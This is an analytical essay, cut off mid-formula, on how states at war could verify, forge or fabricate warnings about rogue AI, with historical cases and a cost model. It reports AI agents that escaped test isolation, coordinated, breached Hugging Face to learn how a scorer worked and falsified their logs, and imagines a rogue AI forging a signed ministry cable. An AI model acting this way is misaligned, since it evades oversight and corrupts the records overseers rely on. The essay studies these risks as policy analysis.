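# Forged and fabricated rogue AI warnings between states at war

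## How a rogue AI warning could pass between enemies

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside its operators' control and resists or evades attempts to stop it. If one appeared during a war, the government that noticed it first might have reason to warn the enemy, because the AI could spread across the front line and might be running on some of the enemy's computers. The government would ask the enemy to shut some of those computers down. The warning would probably arrive through a neutral diplomat, and the enemy would have to consider whether the sender had made it up, or whether someone else had written it. Nobody has documented a forged rogue AI warning, and very little has been written on this exact question, so the case for worrying about one rests largely on analogy with other kinds of message.

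### What would count as an emergency

Researchers disagree about when an AI malfunction becomes an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a strict definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues: one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Some such cases would be accidents, for instance when many automated systems interact faster than people can supervise them. Others, including those involving a rogue AI, would be adversarial, meaning that an AI system works to undermine human control.

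*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, uses a looser definition that covers any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The study also found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response. Even two friendly governments would therefore have no common scale for judging what they were seeing. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, remarking that catastrophic cases may often be easier to recognize than milder ones. That is plausible, but a warning is most useful before the catastrophe, when the signs are still faint.

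### Why both sides might want to stop it

Stopping a rogue AI would mean taking away the things it runs on, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centers, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Gruetzemacher divides the work into two steps. Containment halts the system's activity by cutting it off from these resources, and neutralization removes the threat before anybody switches the machines back on. Neutralization has to come before service is restored because a contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, which could then restart. In a war, each side would therefore have an interest in the other cleaning its computers too, since a state that had cleaned every machine it owned could still face the same system again, restarted from a server in enemy territory.

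Gruetzemacher thinks a government facing copies of a rogue AI abroad must either coordinate with the other state or violate its sovereignty. A state at war is already violating its enemy's sovereignty, so it might bomb or hack the data centers running the copies. Asking the enemy to cooperate makes more sense when the data centers are out of reach, or when the enemy would mistake the strike for an ordinary attack and retaliate.

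Enemies may not share an interest in stopping a rogue AI. If a rogue system wrecked only one side's supply depots, the other side might see it as good luck, so a warning would have to persuade its readers that they were in danger too. In peacetime, at least, rival governments do recognize the same danger. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The same year, a Chinese standards committee added "prevent loss of control" as a principle in its safety framework. California's 2025 law on large AI developers also covers models that might evade their developer's control. But these plans and laws don't show how a government would act on the concern during a war.

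### Who carries the message

Governments at war often have no working embassies in each other's capitals. Diplomatic law allows a state to entrust its embassy building and the protection of its interests to a third state that the host government accepts. A neutral state with this formal charge is called a protecting power. "Intermediary" is a broader term for any state or body that carries messages between two parties that do not talk directly. A hotline is a standing direct link between governments for use in a crisis, with agreed equipment and procedures. The United States and China, which are rivals but at peace, plan a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Enemies at war may never have built a hotline, or may have stopped answering it, and the protecting power is then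 probably the best official route left.

In a hypothetical case, states A and B have been at war for four months, and a neutral state, N, looks after A's interests in B.

A warning could begin with analysts in A's military cyber command noticing AI agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The agents are copying themselves between rented servers in several countries. No unit in A admits to running them, and some of the traffic leads to two large data centers in B. A warning could also be false. A's intelligence chiefs could invent the agents when the analysts have seen nothing, or somebody could plant traces for the analysts to find, so that A passes on a falsehood in good faith. The warning may also go no further than the analysts, because telling B what A has seen on B's networks would reveal that A was inside them.

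By breakfast the foreign ministry has an eleven-page technical report, which it condenses into a one-page note. Intelligence officers remove anything that would reveal their sources, which probably includes the best evidence. A drafter who wants B to take notice changes "may have escaped control" to "has escaped control". The minister is traveling and does not sign until noon. Before then, a disloyal official or an intruder on the ministry's network could alter the note or fabricate one that no minister has seen.

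A courier takes the note to N's embassy in A's capital. The staff know the ministry's usual couriers, so an impostor would have to deceive the staff in person, or send the note electronically and hope that nobody called the ministry to check.

N's embassy cables the text to its capital, where officials read it before sending it on. They worry that B may blame N for delivering a false alarm, or that the world may blame N for withholding a true one, so they spend the evening asking A for clarification. A translator puts the note into B's language. At this stage, anyone with access to N's systems could change a single line, such as the one naming the data centers, or insert a whole warning that A never sent. A real ambassador, acting in good faith, would then deliver the altered or fabricated warning to B.

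The ambassador delivers the note to B's foreign ministry on Wednesday morning. A desk officer may take it for propaganda and file it, or B's generals may see it first and keep it from the cabinet. If the note gets through, B's crisis committee meets at two in the afternoon and reads a summary of a translation of the one-page note. By then, thirty-six hours have passed since A's analysts saw the agents. Any questions from B must go back along the same route, with the same risks.

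### The claim, the evidence and the request

Without its diplomatic courtesies, A's note comes down to this:

- a claim: AI agents that nobody controls are spreading through servers in both countries;
- supporting evidence: a list of network addresses in B, with times and a sample of the agents' code;
- a request: disconnect two named data centers from all outside networks for 72 hours.

B's officials can accept one part of the warning and reject another. They can check some of the evidence themselves, because their engineers can examine the listed addresses on B's own machines without trusting A or N, though they would be wise to open A's code sample only on isolated equipment. If the engineers find agents at those addresses, they still won't know whether anyone controls them. An attack tool under A's command could leave the same traces, and to rule that out B would have to prove that no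 person anywhere is giving the agents orders.

Even if A's claim is true, A still needs to justify asking B to disconnect the two data centers. Disconnecting them does little good if the agents have already moved to a third, and B's hospitals or air defenses may depend on the two that A has named. The request is also the part of the warning that matters most to a liar who wants those machines off.

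### How a real alarm looked in July 2026

A break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests how little the first people to notice a rogue AI would know. Developers use Hugging Face's platform to share AI models and data. On July 16 the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out from end to end. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and could reconstruct much of what the intruder had done, but it did not know which AI model was behind the attack. It said the model could have been a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had broken or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both possibilities suggest a human attacker, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

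On July 21 OpenAI (2026), the maker of ChatGPT, announced that the agents were its own models and had broken into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the announcement came five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

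OpenAI had been slow to connect its own testing to the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's later technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced the activity to a test and let it continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had compromised an internal service and took it offline. Testing resumed two days later, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13. On July 17, after reading of the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI did not at first connect a new alert on July 19 to the intrusion either. The two companies made the connection on July 20, when they compared their findings and saw that OpenAI had recovered the same stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

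The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had said in July that the models were after the test solutions, so the best explanation for the attack changed within five weeks, even in peacetime and with the company's cooperation.

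METR's account has limits too. The investigators had more than a thousand records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI tools that they called often unreliable. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records the investigators evaluated. Simon (2026), a Microsoft Security researcher outside the investigation, notes in *The Crowd in the Machine* that it may overstate how well the agents coordinated, and that they acted on a shared false belief about the scoring. The falsified records are the most troubling detail for anyone who has to weigh a warning, because the logs that A's analysts would attach to their note are the kind of evidence that a rogue AI might have edited.

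Whether these agents were a rogue AI depends on how much weight one puts on resistance. They acted outside OpenAI's control and evaded its restrictions, but OpenAI could still switch them off, so the incident falls far below the threshold in Gruetzemacher's definition. Switching them off still took some time, even though OpenAI had every reason to comply and full access to its own machines. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family's work by July 23, then found one more version and shut it down on July 29.

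METR described other incidents like this one, according to The Decoder. It said that Anthropic, another leading developer, had reported agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR itself had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A government that announced an escaped AI system in late 2026 would be describing a recognizable kind of event, though one larger and harder to stop than any in these accounts.

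If the two companies were on opposite sides of a war, the victim's engineers in B would see an AI-driven attack on an important company and reasonably conclude that A was behind it. If A then told B that the agents were its own but that it had never ordered the attack, the message would be true but would sound like an excuse. To repeat the comparison that settled the question in July, each government would have to show the other which of its own systems the agents had entered and what they had taken.

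*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on a similar situation. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers, responding to a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In every run, participants argued about who was responsible, because their plans depended on it. An attack by China would be an act of war and would call for military moves to preempt China elsewhere, such as around Taiwan, while a rogue AI would call for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Participants thought it would be very hard to do both at once, and doubted whether the government could carry out a wide shutdown of the systems at risk.

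The exercise had only four runs, and its designers built it around loss of control, so it cannot show how often real officials would guess right. It does show how much depends on knowing that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The designers told the players this at the start of the second turn, one week later in game time, whereas B's committee has only A's note as evidence.

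## The different ways a warning can be false

B's crisis committee needs answers to five separate questions about A's warning, because the warning can be false in one respect and sound in the others. Hearing only that it is "false" would not help the committee much, since that could mean that A lied or that A never sent the note, which may still describe a real emergency.

1. Did the named state send it? Suppose a third state, C, has been spying on B's networks and sees the agents there. C wants B to act but does not want to admit how it knows, so it puts A's name on the note. Everything in the note is true except the name.
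2. Did it arrive unchanged? A sends a true warning, and an intruder on N's network changes the request from 72 hours offline to three weeks. The emergency is real, but A never asked for the longer shutdown.
3. Did the sender have authority to speak for the state? The head of A's cyber command cannot get the minister to sign, and hands an accurate note to N's ambassador anyway as A's official warning.
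4. Did the sender believe it? A's ministers invent a rogue AI because they want two of B's data centers switched off. Unknown to them, there really is one running in both.
5. Is it true? A's analysts mistake a criminal gang's hacking tool for agents that nobody controls, and A passes the mistake on in good faith.

Some of these cases are artificial, especially the lie that turns out to be true, and real warnings would often fail in several ways at once. The question of authority applies only to people inside the named state, so it does not apply to C's spies. A genuine warning can also be out of date. If somebody intercepts one in March and delivers it again in June, the text is unchanged but the emergency may be long over.

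Computer scientists met similar distinctions when they designed ways for machines to identify one another. Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out rules for what each party to an exchange may conclude from the messages it sees. Applied to A and B, the reasoning runs as follows:

- If B believes that only A and B hold a certain secret key, and B receives a statement encrypted with that key, B may conclude that A once said it.
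- If B also believes that the statement is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, B may conclude that A believes it now.
- If B also believes that A has jurisdiction over the matter, meaning that A is an authority on it, B may conclude that the statement is true.

Between enemies, the weak step is from "said" to "believes". Burrows and colleagues assume that the parties believe what they send, and do not try to deal with untrustworthy ones. That assumption is reasonable for a file server, but B would need an argument for applying it to A. Jurisdiction is also doubtful. A may be the authority on AI systems it built, but B is better placed to find out what is running in B's data centers.

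A government is also made up of many people, only some of whom can make commitments on its behalf. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) addresses a version of this problem for computers. It defines a "speaks for" relation, which a computer can use to determine whose authority is behind a request when one party acts under powers delegated by another. A could borrow the idea and tell B in advance which officials speak for it on AI emergencies. A would have to update the list whenever a minister changed, and the list would not show whether the minister had approved a particular note.

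### Forgeries, lies and mistakes

A forged warning is one that the named state did not send, or that somebody altered on the way. C's note is a forgery even though the emergency is real. A fabricated alarm is one that a state really sent, knowing it was false. A false warning that the state believed when it sent it is an honest mistake.

In a staged incident, somebody fakes evidence by planting traces or arranging events to make it look as if a rogue AI is at work. If A plants the traces on B's servers and then warns B about them, the staging supports a fabricated warning. If C plants them and A finds them, A's warning is an honest mistake, and studying A's motives would not help B discover that it is false.

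State A could also attack state B with its own AI agents and then blame a rogue AI. The agents and the damage would be real, but A would be lying about who gives the orders. A fabricated alarm is meant to make B do something, such as disconnect a data center, whereas this excuse is meant to stop B from retaliating. Engineers who searched B's servers might expose a fabricated alarm by finding nothing, but the same search would seem to support the excuse, since they would find agents where A said they were. A could also combine the two by attacking B, blaming a rogue AI and then asking B to switch off more machines for safety.

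### The Ems telegram of 1870

In July 1870 France and Prussia were quarreling over the Spanish throne. A relative of King Wilhelm I of Prussia had accepted an offer of the throne, but his family had withdrawn his candidacy after French protests. The French ambassador, Count Benedetti, then approached the king at the spa town of Ems and demanded a promise never to approve such a candidacy again. An official, Heinrich Abeken, telegraphed an account to Chancellor Otto von Bismarck in Berlin, and Bismarck released a shorter version to the press.

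Bismarck's *Original and Edited Versions of the Ems Dispatch (July 13, 1870)* contains both Abeken's telegram and the press version. In the telegram, the king refuses the demand "somewhat severely", but explains that he has had no news yet from the candidate's family. When the news comes, he sends an adjutant to tell Benedetti that it confirms what the ambassador had already heard from Paris, and that he has nothing further to say. Bismarck cut the king's explanation and the confirming news, but kept the demand, the king's refusal to see the ambassador again and the message that he had nothing further to say. Without the missing context, a remark that had closed a piece of business sounds like a snub.

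In *Bismarck Remembers the Evening the Ems Dispatch was Edited*, Bismarck says he struck out words "without adding or altering". He says the shorter text made an unfinished negotiation look like a final decision, and that he wanted France to take offense and attack. The editors advise readers to be skeptical of the memoir, and a comparison with the documents supports them. The press version opens with a clause that is not in Abeken's telegram, about Spain officially informing France of the withdrawal. Bismarck also remembered a royal command to publish at once, but the king had left that decision to him.

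Bismarck had permission to publish the king's account, but he changed it in Berlin before releasing it to the press. The French could read exactly what he had released. Had he been able to attach a digital signature, a tag made with a private key that anyone can check with the matching public key, it would have passed. The text misled by omission. Prussia really issued it, so it was not a forgery, and it contained too little outright falsehood to resemble a fabricated alarm.

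State A's foreign ministry could easily distort its own analysts' report, as Bismarck did with the Ems telegram. A drafter who turned "may have escaped control" into "has escaped control" would change the wording more than Bismarck did, and no check on the message's route from A to State B would catch it. B would be wise to ask for the analysts' report as well as the minister's note.

The edited telegram was only one cause of the war. Real Time History's *Glory & Defeat Week 1* describes a French council of ministers that was divided on July 14 and at first accepted Emperor Napoleon III's proposal for an international conference. The empress and the war minister then pressed him to drop the conference and mobilize, and he gave in. France declared war on July 19. A misleading AI warning would probably also do the most harm in a government where some faction already wanted to do what the warning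 recommended.

### The journalist and the KGB officer

On October 26, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, John Scali of ABC News had lunch in Washington with Aleksandr Feklisov, who headed the city's KGB (Soviet intelligence) station and went by the name Fomin. Scali then took the outline of a settlement to the State Department. Under its terms, the bases in Cuba would be dismantled under United Nations supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons again, and the United States would promise not to invade.

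Scali and Feklisov disagreed about who first suggested removing the missiles in return for a guarantee. In Scali's *Memorandum From ABC Correspondent John Scali*, Feklisov asks whether the State Department would be interested in such terms. In the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Soviet Intelligence Report on Meeting with Scali and American Proposal* (1962), Scali wonders why Castro does not offer them, and comes back that evening with a proposal from the "highest authorities" in Washington.

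Secretary of State Dean Rusk took the terms for the first concrete Soviet offer, and the administration used them to interpret a vaguer letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that arrived the same day. President Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev personally. But Fursenko and Naftali, in *Using KGB Documents*, found strong signs in Soviet intelligence files that the terms had not originated in Moscow. Feklisov's cable had to explain who Scali was, which would have been unnecessary if Moscow had been using him as a channel. The cable reached Moscow nearly a day after Khrushchev had sent his letter, and then sat for four hours in the office of the KGB's chairman.

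Washington knew who Feklisov was, since the FBI had told Scali that he was the KGB's station chief, but it wrongly inferred his authority from his position. According to The Independent, even KGB headquarters did not know what he was doing, and his information about Kennedy's circle was third-hand gossip from a military intelligence officer and a bartender at the National Press Club.

Feklisov was more careful about Scali. When they met again that evening, he asked repeatedly whether Scali spoke for the White House. By then Scali did, because Rusk had sent him, but an impostor could have given the same answer. Asking the Soviet embassy about Feklisov might not have helped either. Fursenko and Naftali cite a Soviet diplomat who recalled that neither he nor the ambassador could tell which of the two men had made the proposal.

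The terms were close to the public settlement of October 28. Fursenko and Naftali suggest that the two men had arrived at a formula that the United Nations secretary-general, U Thant, and others had been proposing since October 24. By October 28, Kennedy had also sent his brother Robert to the Soviet ambassador with an additional secret offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. So Washington misjudged the speaker's authority but still got a fair idea of what Moscow might accept. B could be similarly lucky with the unauthorized but accurate note from the head of A's cyber command, and it would be a mistake to discard that note merely because the minister had not signed it.

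### A true warning from a rogue AI

In a harder case, A's foreign ministry uses an AI system to draft and encrypt its cables, and the system has escaped its operators' control without anyone noticing. It detects a different AI spreading through servers in A and B, perhaps because the two AIs compete for the same machines. It writes an accurate warning in the minister's name, signs it with the ministry's key and sends it to N's embassy.

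B's cryptographers would find nothing wrong, because the note came from the ministry's own equipment and nobody altered it on the way. The signature shows only that someone or something used A's key. This is endpoint compromise, which means control of the sender's or receiver's equipment, and it lets false messages pass every check on the line. The message here happens to be true, but it is still a forged warning because nobody with authority in A decided to send it.

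It is less clear whether the sender believed the warning. Burrows and colleagues apply "believes" to computers as well as people, meaning in part that a party may act as though a statement is true. If the ministry's AI had moved its own copies off the servers it named, B would have some reason to think it took the danger seriously. But B would be unlikely to see this happen, and an AI trying to convince B might move a few copies for show.

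A cautious B would try a call-back, contacting the supposed sender over a separate, previously agreed route. A's minister would truthfully reply that A had sent no warning and knew of no rogue AI. B would then be tempted to dismiss the note as a hoax while the agents kept spreading through its servers. Although the minister's denial is good evidence that A didn't send the note, it is very poor evidence that B's machines are free of rogue agents.

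B would do better to inspect the servers anyway. It should also consider telling A about the signature, because a validly signed note that no minister approved suggests that a spy, a disloyal official or a rogue AI has access to the ministry's key. B should still be suspicious of the request, because an AI system competing for machines might name the data centers its rival needs and leave out the ones it is using.

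The table below sets out what could answer each question, and how the answer could still mislead B.

| Question | What can answer it | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Did the named state send it? | Cryptography: a check that the sender used the state's key | An intruder, a disloyal official or a rogue AI may be using the key |
| Did it arrive unchanged? | Cryptography: a check on the text and its date | Someone may have changed the meaning before signing, as Bismarck did before publishing |
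| Did the sender have authority to speak for the state? | Procedure: an agreed list of officials and a call-back | The list may be out of date, or the official who answers may not know what colleagues have sent |
| Did the sender believe it? | Reasoning about motives: what the sender gains if B complies, and whether it follows its own advice | An honest sender may also gain, and a determined liar may accept some costs |
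| Is it true? | Evidence: B's inspection of its own machines, and reports from states with no stake in the war | Someone may have planted the traces, and real agents may be under human orders |

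## Why a state might fabricate a rogue AI emergency

State A asked B to disconnect two data centers for 72 hours. If A's ministers invented the rogue AI to get those machines switched off, they must have expected the lie to pay. For that, four things have to be true:

1. The enemy would act on the warning.
2. Acting would hurt the enemy more than the sender.
3. The sender could produce convincing evidence.
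4. Exposure would cost the sender less than it gained from the lie.

All four are open to doubt, though a government could misjudge any of them and lie anyway.

### Whether the enemy would act

The RAND exercise about the cyberattack on Los Angeles provides some evidence that a government would act. Before the players knew who was responsible, they looked for steps that would make sense whoever it was. Smith and colleagues list isolating suspect data centers as one such step. Players also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. Anyone writing a false warning could exploit both tendencies by naming a data center and saying that the AI agents were about to do something worse.

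In all four runs, the players wanted a back channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI, so they were at least willing to discuss the problem with a rival. But their own briefers, not an enemy, had told them the rogue AI was real.

B might also believe the warning and be unable to comply. The RAND players had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to unplug, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors instead. They expected to need help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of them abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington that April, in which players had to respond to ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI lab. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for such a situation.

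In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a set of scenarios to rate 13 things a government might have to do in an AI crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so being unable to do even one of those 12 would ruin the response. They also thought governments would be less able to improvise in a loss of control than in an AI-assisted biological or cyber attack. The study was a small pilot in which the research team did the rating itself, and the team considers the results tentative.

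These doubts apply mainly to large shutdowns. A wartime government could probably disconnect two named data centers by sending engineers and a few soldiers to each site. A state that faked a warning and wanted its enemy to comply would therefore ask for a small, specific shutdown.

The harder obstacle for A is that B knows the warning comes from an enemy. B's generals can see that A wants those data centers shut down, so the warning will work only if they think A rarely lies about such things. The model below addresses how rare they must believe such lies to be.

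### Whom a shutdown would hurt

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will sabotage their rivals' AI projects. A rival with a very powerful AI could lose control of it and endanger everybody, or keep control and dominate everybody else, so other states would have reason to stop the project either way. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and expect it to deter states from racing ahead.

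They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, from the least to the most aggressive:

- spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings;
- covert sabotage, such as spoiling the training of an AI model or making its chips fail more often;
- open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them;
- physical attacks on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

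A fabricated alarm would fit among the covert methods on this ladder, though it is not listed there. It might appeal to A because B's own engineers would do the damage, and A would not need access to anything. If A's ministers sincerely believed that B's most advanced AI would escape within a year, they could also persuade themselves that it was right to announce the escape before it happened.

But Hendrycks and colleagues also weaken the case for lying, because they think sabotage is fairly easy. In their view, no state can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. A state already at war could fire one instead of lying. The lie is more useful when A cannot reach the site or cares about the timing. If B's air defenses relied on the two data centers, a 72-hour shutdown on the eve of an offensive could help A more than destroying either building a month later.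 The RAND players had a similar fear, and asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage while the United States dealt with the attack.

The damage also depends on how much each side relies on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe economies and armed forces that gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that switching it off becomes ruinous. If B relied on AI more than A did, B would suffer more from any given shutdown, and A would have less to fear if B replied with false alarms.

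However, a big enough shutdown would hurt A too. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic measures that the United States might take quickly and without other countries' help. The rogue AI would be spreading around the world and threatening catastrophe, so the government would accept a great deal of collateral damage.

One measure against a rogue AI is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and around 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal-sided building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the data centers might survive while the power grid failed. The detonations would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear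 powers, so it would be extremely reckless for state A to provoke its enemy into trying this.

Another is to shut down the internet, for which Vermeer considers several methods:

- Governments could switch off the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run these servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could probably use the numerical addresses directly.
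- Network companies could withdraw the routing announcements that tell other networks how to reach them. Most of the largest companies are probably outside the United States, so one government would struggle to make them all do it at once.
- Engineers could cut the physical connections. There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but plenty of other routes would remain.

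Any of these would disrupt banking, traffic control, factories and military communications, probably in A as well as B. They would also only contain the AI, so somebody would still have to remove it, without the internet to coordinate the work.

The remaining option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. Others, called "hunter/killer" programs, would find its copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. They would also have to break into computers and stay there. If A's note offered B a hunter program to clean B's servers, B would be letting an enemy's hacking tool into its networks by accepting.

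Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data center, but suggests that they would probably be better when the authorities know which sites to target. So B's committee cannot use the assessment to estimate the harm from losing two data centers for 72 hours. The assessment does suggest that a worldwide shutdown would be a poor choice of request for a liar, since B could not carry it out alone and A would be harmed too. A liar would more likely name a few sites and a short period. An honest warning might look much the same, because an honest sender also wants the enemy to comply and so has the same reasons to keep the request modest.

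### Whether A could make the evidence

On February 9, 2018, malicious software that became known as Olympic Destroyer struck the computers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, says the attack temporarily paralyzed computer systems ahead of the opening ceremony and shut down display monitors. Kaspersky's researchers found that whoever wrote the software had disguised it as the work of North Korean hackers.

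Olympic Destroyer included a wiper, a program that erases files. According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, the wiper deleted files in much the same way as programs by Lazarus, a hacking group that researchers associate with North Korea. The resemblance was weak evidence because the code was fairly simple. A better clue was the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to the files they produce, which records which tools made the program and how many pieces each one contributed. The wiper's header was identical to that of a known Lazarus program, which suggested that the same people had built both on the same setup.

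The analysts then checked whether the header matched the rest of the wiper. According to the header, the wiper was built with Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's toolset. But the wiper referred to a Windows file that did not exist when that version came out, and it began with start-up code that only the 2010 version produces. A nearly identical program built with the 2010 tools had a completely different header. Somebody had copied the wiper's header from the Lazarus program.

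Somebody uploaded a second copy of the wiper to a virus-scanning service from France a few hours after the attack. This copy had what looked like its genuine header. Its time stamp showed that the attackers had built it after hitting hotels in Pyeongchang. They had also removed a 60-minute delay before the computers shut down. Kaspersky's analysts think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to disguise this copy.

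Kaspersky gave two slightly different accounts of how close the trick came to fooling it. On Securelist, its analysts say they spotted the match on February 13 and suspected a trick from the beginning because it seemed too good to be true. But in its announcement, carried by TMCnet (2018), the company says the match and other similarities led them to conclude at first that Lazarus was responsible. They looked again because the motive made little sense and other details they found at the site in South Korea did not fit. Perhaps suspicions differed within the team. Kaspersky published its findings on March 8, 27 days after the attack.

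SecurityWeek reports that Kaspersky also found signs of a hacking group widely thought to work for the Russian government, and that the security company Intezer found links to China. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) says that the indictment accuses two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. No court had tested these accusations when the department announced them. Prosecutors described the attempt to blame North Korea as a failed "false flag", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian intelligence officers charged by US for cyberattacks*.

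The case shows that a government's hackers could probably plant a clue that experts would take seriously for at least a few days. The clue failed because the forgers had faked only one part of a file, so anyone who compared it with the rest could see that they disagreed. The more evidence A planted on B's servers, the more chances B's engineers would have to find a similar contradiction. But they might not find it within the 72 hours in A's request. Even the matching headers were not discovered until four days after the Olympic attack.

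A staged rogue AI would also be harder to expose than Olympic Destroyer in some ways. The Olympic forgers had to imitate a particular group, and investigators could compare the forgery with that group's earlier work. Nobody has a collection of confirmed rogue AIs to compare with A's sample, so there is no known fingerprint for A to get wrong. And if A released real agents and lied only about who controlled them, investigators would have no false header to find.

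Crisis exercises suggest that officials would struggle to work out who was in control. The RAND players wanted a quick way to establish who owned an AI agent and whether an attack was deliberate or accidental. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for private companies, and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information. In the Institute for Security and Technology's simulation, signs of foreign interference appeared after the first reports of a possible loss of control, along with hints that China might have built an AI as capable as a human. The players, some of whom represented China, had to make decisions while still trying to verify the intelligence. The exercises are evidence that players were confused, but neither measured how often they identified the culprit correctly.

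In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest that civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct fighting between great powers could make a loss of control over AI harder to notice, attribute and stop, partly because many different AI systems and people would be interacting at once. They call this the most speculative part of their argument, and add that AI monitoring and publicly available intelligence might instead make these tasks easier.

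This confusion is of limited use to A, because even good evidence that the agents exist doesn't show that they are outside A's control. B's committee could easily decide that A sent them, and respond by striking A's data centers instead of shutting down its own systems.

### What exposure would cost

A state that lies in peacetime risks its reputation, trade and treaties. States at war have already lost most of these with each other, so they risk less by lying to each other. Exposure can also be slow. More than two and a half years passed between the Olympic attack and the charges against the GRU officers.

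A would also have a good excuse if B found no agents. It could say that its analysts had made a mistake, and outsiders could not tell that the warning was fabricated without a defector, an intercepted order or traces of planted evidence.

If the fabrication were exposed, A would mainly suffer in other ways. N might refuse to carry any more of A's messages, including those about prisoners. Other neutral governments might conclude that A was willing to use a common danger as a weapon. B could copy the trick. Most seriously, A might later find a real rogue AI running in B's data centers and be unable to convince anyone there. How much this last risk would restrain A depends on how likely its ministers think it is and whether they expect to be in office if it happens.

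Suspicion of forgery can do damage even when nobody has lied. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) notes that hackers may use false flags to incriminate someone else and to undermine confidence in security researchers' reports. Once governments know that states fake this sort of evidence, they have a reason to doubt genuine evidence too.

### A model with invented numbers

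We can use a small model to work out how often A could lie before B stopped listening. The model's numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Each month there may or may not be a real rogue AI, and A knows which. B knows only whether a warning has arrived, and has to choose between a full shutdown and doing nothing.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Chance of a real rogue AI in a given month | 1% |
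| h | Chance that A sends an honest warning if there is one | 80% |
| f | Chance that A fabricates a warning if there is none | varies |
| C | Cost to B of a shutdown (not the third state, C) | 1 |
| L | Cost to B of an unchecked rogue AI | 20 |
| e | Share of that cost which a shutdown averts | half |
| G | A's gain when B acts on a lie | 5 |
| D | Cost to A of each lie, whether or not it works | 1 |

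A measures G and D on its own scale, so the numbers do not mean that A gains five times what B loses.

After a warning, the chance that a rogue AI really exists is

p = rh / (rh + (1 − r)f)

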